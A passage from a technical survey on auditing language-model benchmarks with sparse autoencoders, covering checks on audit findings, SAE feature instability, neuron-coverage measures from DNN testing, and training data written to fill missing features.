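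The same approach works for a benchmark. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 2% of traffic, and the auditor tests the model on 100 of them and 100 other questions. If the model gets 60% of the dose questions and 90% of the others right, its unweighted score is 75%. Weighting the two groups by their share of traffic gives 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 90%, or 89.4%. The weighted score better estimates how often users get a correct answer, but it almost completely hides the weakness on doses, so the auditor should also report each group's score. A random sample of 200 questions would have included only about four on doses, too few to detect the weakness.

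*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends combining anonymised production queries with a list of the kinds of request the system should handle, and asking subject experts about important cases that may not appear in the logs. It then recommends sampling from each kind of request, so that common and easy ones don't dominate the test.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale (2026)* uses a similar mixture. Its test sets combine lightly edited real prompts, expert-written prompts for situations users rarely raise, and synthetic prompts that fill the remaining gaps. About 65% of each set stays the same between rounds of testing so scores remain comparable. The other 35% can change as people use the models differently.

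## Checking that an audit finding is real

An audit finding can be wrong because a feature has a misleading label, because a few items produced the pattern by chance, or because the SAE learned an unusual set of features. The checks in this section range from reading the items, which takes minutes, to rewriting them and rerunning the model. An auditor can drop a finding as soon as one check refutes it.

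### Reading the items and testing the label

MATH does test trigonometry, and a page of its precalculus problems is enough to show this. Bohacek and colleagues had reported a gap in its trigonometry coverage, which they found using an SAE for a DeepSeek model.

To check a supposed weakness of a model, the auditor should read items the model got right as well as items it got wrong. Bohacek and colleagues present appeals to intuition as a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B that earlier work had not studied, and illustrate it with one LogicBench item and one WinoGrande item that Llama failed. Llama also failed many items unrelated to intuition, so these two failures are weak evidence for the claim. It is better to take the 30 or so items with the highest values for the intuition feature, hide the scores, and note whether each item really calls for intuition.

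The next check is whether the label fits new texts. In the usual automated test, a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't.

This test can miss a feature that fails to activate on many texts that fit its label, which is the fault that matters most for a benchmark gap. Suppose a trigonometry feature activates on only 30% of texts about trigonometry. The activating passages all fit the label, and the random passages almost never concern trigonometry, so the label could score close to 100%. But a benchmark with five trigonometry problems would still have a 17% chance of never activating the feature ($0.7^5$). The auditor should therefore collect perhaps 20 texts that fit the label, without using the SAE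 to choose them, and count how many activate the feature. If most don't, the feature's failure to activate on the benchmark is only weak evidence that the benchmark lacks the topic.

### Keyword searches and shuffled scores

A keyword search can quickly disprove a reported gap. If trigonometry seems to be missing from a benchmark, the auditor could search for "sine", "cosine" and "tangent" and read the hits. If even one hit tests trigonometry, the subject isn't missing. If none do, a search with dense embeddings may still find items that describe the subject in other words.

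An auditor can shuffle the data to check whether chance could have produced a pattern. To test apparent model weaknesses, the auditor randomly reassigns the model's right and wrong answers among the items within each benchmark, then recalculates every feature's score. This keeps each benchmark's average and the feature values but breaks any link between the features and the model's correctness. If 300 features score at least 20 points below average in the real data and 240 do in a typical shuffle, chance could account for most of the 300. The auditor can repeat the shuffle 1,000 times without running the model again.

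An auditor can check a coverage finding by comparing the benchmark with a random sample of ordinary text that has the same number of tokens. Many features in a large dictionary are rare in any text. If the random sample leaves as many features inactive as the benchmark does, the number of missing features is weak evidence of a coverage gap.

### The stability tests in Competency Gaps

Bohacek and colleagues re-ran their full analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviations over the re-runs were 0.014 for model scores and 0.025 for coverage. For Gemma 2 2B, they were 0.012 and 0.011. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the scores are stable under random subsampling.

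These figures are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of items, because any two re-runs share most of their items. For a plain average, dropping a share $f$ of the items gives a spread of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

times the standard error. With $f$ = 0.2, this is exactly half. Doubling the Llama figures gives roughly 0.028 for model scores and 0.05 for coverage. An error of 0.05 is small next to the average coverage of 1, but most features have coverage well below 1, and the cut-off for a missing feature is about 0.007. Rarely active features may vary less than the average feature does, but the paper gives one figure for the whole dictionary, so readers can't tell.

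Subsampling also can't test whether a missing feature reflects a real gap in the benchmark or whether a feature's label is correct, which are the two things an auditor most needs to know. If no item activates a feature, it will be missing from all 100 re-runs, whether or not the benchmark covers the subject. A wrong label also stays wrong in every re-run. The mislabelled Llama feature for image contrast adjustment, for example, would have nearly the same coverage each time.

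In a second test, Bohacek and colleagues took the 100 features with the best model scores and the 100 with the worst, and removed the 100 items most strongly associated with each group. Removing the items for the best features lowered Llama's median feature score by 0.6% on average, and removing those for the worst raised it by 1.3%. For Gemma, the drop was 0.8% and the rise was 0.5%. The removed items made up less than 1% of the data, and the researchers infer that their method picks out meaningful information about concepts.

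Meaningless features would probably produce similar changes. If every item had random feature values, some features would by chance be strongest on items the model got right. Those would rank as the best features, and removing their items would remove correct answers. If a model gets 6,000 of 10,000 items right, removing 100 correct answers lowers its accuracy from 60% to 59.6%, a relative drop of 0.7%, while removing 100 wrong answers raises it to 60.6%, a relative gain of 1%. Running the same test on shuffled data would show how much of the reported effect meaningless features can produce.

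The third test is the comparison of the Llama and Gemma SAEs, which agreed on themes more than on individual features. These pairs from the paper show how loose the agreement was:

| List | Llama feature | Gemma feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest model scores | "Mathematical differentiation operators and notation" | "Numerical values, counts or measurements" |
| Highest coverage | "New conversation or topic segment boundary marker" | "The start of a document" |
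| Lowest coverage | "Discussions of factual accuracy and consistency checking" | "Terms related to correctness and accuracy in responses or answers" |
| Lowest coverage | "The assistant explains how it processes and handles information" | "Phrases related to instructions or operational processes" |

The two features about accuracy are close in meaning. Differentiation and counting are both mathematical, but a developer would address them with different training data. Each dictionary has thousands of features, so a person looking for matching themes will find some, and Bohacek and colleagues don't estimate how many would match by chance. They describe the agreement as qualitative and consider that enough for a tool that suggests gaps.

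One of the paper's main conclusions, that benchmarks neglect a model's reflection on its own limits, is hard to see in the Gemma results. The published examples of features missing for Gemma are repeated characters, programming syntax, academic citations, expressions of uncertainty, and terms for data storage. Only the uncertainty feature is close to reflection on limits. Gemma's SAE may have few features about assistants, in which case the Llama result would depend on the choice of SAE.

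### Repeating the audit with another SAE

The closest repeat uses an SAE with the same design and training data but a different seed, the number that sets its random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so this is practical for an auditor of a small model. An auditor who can't train SAEs can use another published SAE for the same model, from a different layer or with a different dictionary size.

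#### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two SAEs share when they are trained with different random seeds. They matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both their encoder directions and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

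Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, and longer training increased that share. SAEs with a penalty on total activity were more consistent than those with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

A feature with a good label in one SAE may be absent from another. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on a test with fresh text. The nearest feature in a second SAE was for characters inside longer words. An audit of a law benchmark could detect that such citations are missing if it used the first SAE, but not if it used the second.

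Agreement between published SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. If SAEs from two layers in that collection give the same finding, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds, on a middle layer of the small model GPT-2. They estimated the probability that feature $i$ reappears in another SAE as

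$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, $e_j^{(k)}$ are the directions in the $k$-th other SAE, and the bracket counts 1 if any of them is close enough. An auditor with four extra SAEs who finds a match in three would estimate 0.75. That was also the average in their study, but most features recurred in nearly every SAE and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

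The unstable features were rarer, activating on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Of their labels, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy by reading only the labels, so an auditor can screen out many doubtful features without training anything. The screen is useful for lists of missing features, which probably contain many unstable ones because rare features are the most likely to be inactive on a benchmark.

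As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not random noise either, but each SAE divided that region differently. Suppose a text has the activation $(1, 1)$ in a two-dimensional region. An SAE with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ represents it with two active features. An SAE with the directions $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$ uses only one, whose value is 1.41. The first SAE therefore gives twice as many active features for the same text, but the length of the activation within the region is 1.41 in both cases. Coverage summed over a group of related features should therefore be more reliable than coverage of any single one, which fits the Llama and Gemma comparison.

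#### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover real features by training four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared in about 1 of every 16 examples and others in only 1 of every 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered directions were the most common ones.

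They then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while forcing each decoder direction to stay close to a random starting value (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on the standard tests:

| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels on new text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
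| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The encoders in these SAEs still learned when each feature should activate. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. To claim that a benchmark contains few items about cooking, the auditor needs a feature that activates on texts about cooking, and a partly random direction could do that. Bohacek and colleagues define a benchmark gap as a concept that the tested model represents but the benchmark fails to bring out. To claim such a gap, the auditor needs evidence beyond a good label score that the feature reflects something in the model. The artificial data also suggest that rare subjects often have no feature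 of their own, so an audit would not report them as missing.

#### Merged features and sparsity settings

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with too few features merges concepts that tend to appear together. In their simplest experiment, they trained a one-feature SAE on data with two concepts, the second of which appeared only when the first did. The feature learned the first concept plus about a quarter as much of the second.

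Suppose the first concept is mathematics and the second is percentages. The merged direction has a weight of 0.97 on mathematics and 0.24 on percentages. Ignoring the encoder's offset, the feature has a value of 0.97 on a geometry question and 1.21 on a percentage question. A test made of percentage questions would therefore seem to contain 25% more mathematics than a geometry test of the same length. The merging was worst in small dictionaries, but it was still present with 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one does, gets worse as dictionaries grow, so an auditor can't avoid both problems by changing the dictionary size.

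An SAE can also learn the wrong features if it allows too few per token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active features learned all 50 correctly. One that allowed only 5 learned mixtures of features, with a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73. An SAE built from the correct features, with the same limit, had a higher error of 4.88, so training favours the wrong features when the limit is too low.

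When the limit on how many features can be active at once is too low, each feature also contains some of the concepts that usually appear with it and a negative amount of those that rarely do. For example, a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. A benchmark item about a French poem on Harry Potter would then activate the poetry feature less than it should. Test makers often write unusual combinations on purpose, so an audit could undercount such items.

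For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the best limit was around 200 features per token, judged by how well the SAE's features detected known properties. Many public SAEs allow fewer than 100, and those in Qwen-Scope allow 50 or 100, although the experiments did not cover Qwen models. To compare settings without labelled data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions $d_1,\dots,d_h$ overlap:

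$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

If this average rises sharply as the limit falls, the limit is probably too low. The measure is less useful for finding the best limit, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. An auditor who has several versions of an SAE can avoid those on the steep part of the curve.

#### Massive activations

In many models, a few activation values are enormous, especially at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations lay along a single direction. SAEs with a fixed limit on active features can build that direction from many different combinations of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in an SAE trained with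 a different seed.

A high reconstruction score can also hide poor reconstruction of everything outside the dominant direction. If $w$ is the share of variation along that direction, the unexplained share of the remaining variation is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained share. With $w$ = 0.97 and 1% of the total unexplained, about a third of the remaining variation is unexplained. Most of the information about an item's subject would be in that remaining variation.

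In a coverage count, a feature with a huge value at the first token gets a high score on every benchmark. It also raises the average that every other feature's sum is divided by, which lowers their coverage. If four features have sums of 8, 2, 2 and 0, the second feature's coverage is 0.67. If massive activations raise the first sum to 80, the second feature's coverage falls to 0.10. Massive activations may partly explain why features for the start of a conversation or document had such high coverage with both the Llama and Gemma SAEs, although these features would activate on every item anyway.

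The remedy depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so the auditor would need an SAE trained with that direction removed. The problem is milder in some published SAEs, whose makers rescaled the activations before training. In the two Gemma 2 models, the most important features were more reproducible than average.

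#### SAE benchmark scores

Choosing the SAE with the best scores on a suite such as SAEBench may not avoid these faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests whether SAEBench's scores stay the same after a change of seed, agree with known features, and distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Delisle and Tan report that Chanin found several of these scores to be noisy and that they sometimes failed to track the recovery of known features.

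*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known and have realistic correlations and hierarchies. The data follow the assumptions behind SAEs exactly, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Passing, however, would not show that an SAE has good features for tax law or trigonometry. An audit can test that more directly with fresh texts on the subjects in question.

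### Editing the items and re-running the model

Showing that a property of the items, such as the foreign names in Qwen3-4B's logic problem, makes a model fail requires an experiment with paired versions of each item, one with the property and one without.

Items on which the model does equally well in both versions don't show which direction the effect goes, so the auditor can count only those where the result changed. Suppose that, of 50 pairs, the model does worse on the edited version in 14, better in 4 and the same in 32. If the edit had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, which has the same proportions but half as many changed pairs, would occur about 18% of the time.

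Switching the feature off inside the model gives results that are harder to interpret than those from editing the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's predictions for the next token changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Features linked to stored facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features linked to operations such as copying a word from the prompt, whose effects varied widely. A feature can therefore have a clear label and influence the model without having one predictable effect, so a single test with the feature switched off could mislead. Editing the text directly tests how the model responds to different items, which is what matters for a benchmark.

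### Known properties and unknown ones

SAEs are usually worse than linear probes at detecting a property that the auditor can already name. A linear probe, the standard alternative, is a simple classifier trained on a model's ordinary activations using labelled examples. According to Chanin and colleagues' summary of the evidence, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes beat SAE features on both familiar and unfamiliar data, even with very few training examples. Wu and colleagues found that simpler methods outperformed SAEs both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. An auditor who wants to count the medical questions in a benchmark would do better to label a few hundred items and train a probe.

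A probe needs labels, though, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a benchmark doesn't know what to label. The argument for SAEs is that they offer thousands of candidate properties without the auditor having to specify what to look for. Poor detection matters less here because the auditor will check each candidate by other means. A feature that activates on only half of the relevant items can still lead the auditor to a pattern.

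The best controlled evidence for this argument comes from a test with planted correlations, where Jiang and colleagues' SAE search found correlations that a language model reading the texts often missed. The phrase that Tulu 3 had learned is stronger evidence in one respect, because the researchers had not planted it. The confirmed gaps in MMLU's history questions also support the argument.

Some evidence also weakens the case for SAEs. Simpler methods matched SAE features when Kantamneni and colleagues looked for faults in datasets, and a public list already showed the gap in SWE-Bench. None of these studies compared an SAE with a careful person given the same time to read the items. A fair test would remove several subjects from a benchmark, give it to auditors with and without an SAE, and count the removed subjects each group found and the false gaps it reported. Until someone runs such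 a test, the claim that SAEs are useful for suggesting what to check is reasonable but is supported by only a few cases.

### False findings and how to catch them

| False finding | How it shows itself | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A subject seems missing but is in the test | Items on the subject don't activate the feature | Keyword search, then fresh texts on the subject |
| The label describes the wrong property | The items with the highest values have little to do with the label | Reading the items |
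| A weakness arises by chance | Few items activate the feature, and shuffled scores give similar results | Shuffling the scores |
| A weakness reflects hard items | Other models fail the same items | Comparing items of equal difficulty, or editing the items |
| A gap depends on one SAE | Another SAE has no similar feature, or activates it on the test | A new seed, or coverage summed over related features |
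| Two merged concepts distort coverage | The feature responds to texts that contain only the second concept | Fresh texts with one concept at a time, or a less sparse SAE |
| Massive activations inflate coverage | The same feature leads on every benchmark and peaks at the first token | Recalculating without the first token, or with an SAE trained without the dominant direction |
| The audit reports no gap because the SAE lacks the feature | No feature label matches a subject the test should cover | A list of required subjects, written before the audit |

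## Whether more coverage makes a better test

After confirming a finding, an auditor can write new items for the missing content, remove items that repeat others, or keep every item and change how much each one counts.

Changing the weights is the cheapest option, but it costs precision. The model that scored 78% on 80 arithmetic and 20 geometry items would score 60%, the average of its 90% and 30%, if the auditor gave each subject half the weight. With weight $w_i$ on item $i$, the test is about as precise as one with

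$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted items. That is 64 here instead of 100, because 20 geometry items now decide half of the score.

All three changes can make a benchmark's feature profile look better. The test itself may be better if it exposes more of a model's failures, ranks models more reliably, or predicts more accurately how they behave in use. Improving one of these can worsen another. Williams and colleagues found that prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved were much worse than ordinary prompts at predicting how misbehaviour would change in deployment. And an item that every model fails exposes a failure but doesn't help rank the models.

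### Neuron coverage

Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A line that no test runs may contain a bug that nobody has seen. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines and the network's behaviour depends on numbers set in training. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons, the units that each produce one number inside a network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold:

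$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $t$ the threshold, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, scaled to between 0 and 1 within its layer.

Suppose a network has four neurons and the test has two images.

| Neuron | Output for image 1 | Output for image 2 |
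|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the first image activates A and B, so coverage is 50%. The second image adds C and raises coverage to 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, only A counts and coverage is 25%.

*DeepXplore* reported that the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. This share, called neuron coverage, suggested that even a large test leaves much of a network unexamined. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that unusual inputs can still reveal faults after coverage is complete.

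The threshold probably explains much of the disagreement. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of small image sets on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

#### Later measures

Researchers soon proposed finer measures. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into $k$ sections and measures the share of sections that the test reaches. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and is split into five sections, test outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of them, or 40%. Boundary coverage instead counts outputs that fall outside the training range.

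Surprise adequacy compares a test input with the training data. It rests on the idea, as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, that a good test should contain inputs that are surprising given what the network learned from. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance between the input's activations $a$ and the training activations, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

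$$D(x) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

For a single neuron, the distance is how many standard deviations its activation is from its training mean. If the neuron averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, an input that produces 16 has a distance of 3. Surprise coverage is the share of the range of these distances that a test reaches, so a good score requires both ordinary and unusual inputs.

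### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests, using six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They started with two adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network misreads it. To each attack they added a second goal, spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons so that more of them activate. By varying the weight on this goal and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

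They then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of a test set. Each row of the table covers 64 correlations from different combinations of network, attack and threshold (and, for naturalness, two scores). Correlations of at least 0.7 count as strong.

| Quality of the test set | Measure | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | Share of altered images that the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
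| Looks natural | Two standard scores for the realism of images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Draws varied answers | How evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

As the weight on the coverage goal rose from zero to its highest setting, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this drop would probably occur with any second goal, because an attack that must meet two goals has less room to succeed at either. The drop is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than the table is.

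Raising coverage made the network's predictions uneven because images of the digit 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits. The easiest way to raise coverage is therefore to make other digits look like an 8. In one experiment, the researchers started with equal numbers of all ten digits and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8. A benchmark's makers could make the same mistake by adding long documents, which activate many SAE features whatever they test.

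Even if every neuron stood for one concept, full coverage would be a weak target. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. An image with a vehicle and a stop sign would activate both neurons, but it wouldn't test how the network handles a stop sign on an empty road.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared a coverage-driven test generator with an ordinary gradient-based attack. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained models on the generated tests and found that higher coverage did not produce better models and that the coverage-driven generator was less effective than the attack. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why earlier work had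 looked more promising. The generators probably found faults more because they searched for inputs that cause errors than because they reached high coverage.

#### Attempts to repair the measure

One response to these results is that single neurons are the wrong thing to count, because neurons in a layer work together. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which uses the variances of a layer's neurons and the covariances between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that it isn't a proper coverage measure. They say coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum.

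If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger test contains everything in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the value, but then the order of the inputs matters. If +5 and −5 come first, all four inputs count and the result is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the result is 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the value by up to 10.42%.

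Kim and colleagues also criticise the evidence for Neural Coverage. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a more diverse test must have higher coverage, and judged each measure by whether it ranked more diverse tests higher. Kim and colleagues object that diversity and coverage are different things. A thousand random photographs are diverse, for example, but they may include no stop sign at night.

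The same requirements apply to SAE features. The coverage score in Competency Gaps breaks the rule that adding tests should never lower coverage, because a feature's score can fall when someone adds items that activate other features. A simpler measure, the share of chosen features that at least one item activates, meets all three requirements. Neuron coverage also meets them, but it was still not a good guide to better tests.

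Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which uses a separate network to turn each input into a short list of latent features and counts the combinations of features that a test reaches. This count correlates strongly with the number of faults found. Like an SAE audit with a reader model, the method describes the inputs without looking inside the network under test. Because it counts combinations, an image with a vehicle and a stop sign would not stand in for an image with only a stop sign. The result makes it reasonable to try feature coverage on language-model benchmarks, though one measure's success doesn't mean another will work.

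The objection to single neurons also applies less to SAE features, which are closer to separate concepts. Recent work on language models has used these features mainly to describe tests. Bohacek and colleagues and the Qwen team, for example, counted missing and shared features. The evidence that acting on missing features helps comes from work on training data.

### Training data written for missing features

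*Less is Enough* describes a method for adding training examples to a small starting dataset. The researchers list the task-relevant features that a large reference collection activates but the starting dataset does not. For each missing feature, a language model writes several candidate texts from the feature's label. The researchers pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then show the model both as a guide for writing more. They keep only the new texts that activate the feature above a threshold.

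The table compares the resulting models with a baseline and with the best of seven other ways of generating training data. The toxicity score measures how well a detector ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. Reward modelling means predicting which response people prefer. The last row gives the share of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo that each model won.

| Task | Baseline | Best other method | Missing-feature method |
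|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Instruction following | 1.8% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

The gain in instruction following is large. For toxicity, the lead over the next best method is 3.8 points, but each score has a reported spread of about 4 points, so it is uncertain which of the two is better. The toxicity result also depends on the set-up. In a comparison across model families, the same Llama model started from the same baseline but reached only 49.1, perhaps because the researchers wrote fewer examples per feature.

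*Less is Enough* reports a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and the toxicity score. That figure alone could reflect the amount of data, since larger datasets tend to cover more features. A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers held the number of new examples at 200 while covering 30%, 60%, 90% and then all of the missing features. The score rose at each step. However, the method looks less suited to reasoning. The researchers say that features from a single layer may not capture it, based partly on early results with GSM8K and a coding benchmark.

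#### Safety training with Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* applies a similar method to safety training. A language model picks out safety-relevant features, then writes requests and suitable responses for the features that the existing data miss. The Qwen team keep a request only if it activates its target feature. Their examples activated 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of examples written without targets. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus one of these sets of safety examples:

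| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 written without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 written for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Safety accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. It was 5.75 points higher with the targeted examples than with the examples written without targets. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Slightly more harmful requests succeeded, 24% against 20%. All the published error rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 requests of each kind. If so, chance could explain the rise in successful harmful requests, but not the fall in needless refusals. The targeted data made the model more useful, but there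 is no sign that they made it harder to misuse.

#### Selecting problems for reinforcement learning

Coverage can also guide the choice among existing examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, select mathematics problems for a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. They group SAE features into 256 clusters and choose problems whose content differs from those already chosen. They also weight problems by how often the model solves them. If it solves $s$ of $G$ attempts, one of the weights is

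$$r = \frac{(s+1)(G-s+1)}{(G+2)(G+3)}$$

With eight attempts, a problem the model solves four times has a weight of 0.23, and one it always or never solves has a weight of 0.08. The model learns little from training on a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward.

Each method chose 20% of the available problems. The table gives accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks after training.

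| Model | Random choice | Best other method | IRDS | IRDS without SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.5% | 50.2% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 21.5% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the clusters with dense vectors of the same length, which lowered scores by 1.1 to 4.5 points. Removing the weight $r$ lowered scores far more, by 4.1 points for Llama and up to 19.1 for Qwen3-4B. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty therefore mattered more than describing their content with SAE features. Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the largest gains were on tests with only 30 to 60 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

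### Why better training data do not mean a better test

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the training data, kept existing tests fixed, and counted a higher score as an improvement. They relied on the tests being good, so their results can't show that adding the same kinds of examples to a test would improve it.

A training example is useful if the model learns from it, while a test item is useful if the model's answer reveals something about its ability that the other items don't. If every model fails a problem, a worked solution may be excellent training material, but the problem can't separate the models in a test.

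Errors also do more harm in a test than in training data. A model can often learn from a dataset in which 5% of the answers are wrong. But if 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that has memorised the wrong answers can score higher. For example, many of the images generated by *DeepXplore* and a later tool called DeepTest were completely white but kept the label of the original driving scene, so no person or program could have answered them correctly.

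The Qwen team note that higher feature coverage with their method does not guarantee better behaviour after training, so they measured behaviour separately. For the same reason, a benchmark's makers need a measure other than coverage.

### Items that raise coverage without testing anything

If benchmark makers use coverage as a target, they can reach it with worthless items. For example, if an audit of an arithmetic and geometry test finds that no question activates a trigonometry feature, a writer could add this one: "A trigonometry teacher who loves sines and cosines buys 12 pens and loses 5. How many are left?" The question would probably activate the feature and remove the reported gap, even though it tests only subtraction.

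Examples written to raise coverage can end up too easy without anyone intending it. A language model given only a feature's label will tend to write texts that name the subject, and a filter that keeps the strongest activations favours the most obvious ones. One example in *Less is Enough*, written for a feature about robbery, asks what to steal from a rich neighbour without getting caught. It may be a good training example for a toxicity detector, but nearly any detector would flag it in a test, so it would raise coverage without separating good detectors from poor ones.

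A reviewer can catch many such items by removing the words that activate the feature. If the pen question has the same answer and needs the same steps without the trigonometry teacher, it doesn't test trigonometry. Before seeing which feature an item was meant to cover, the reviewer should write down what a solver must know. The makers can also give the new items to models or people known to differ in the skill. If those who know trigonometry do no better than those who don't, the items fail to test it, even if they activate the feature.

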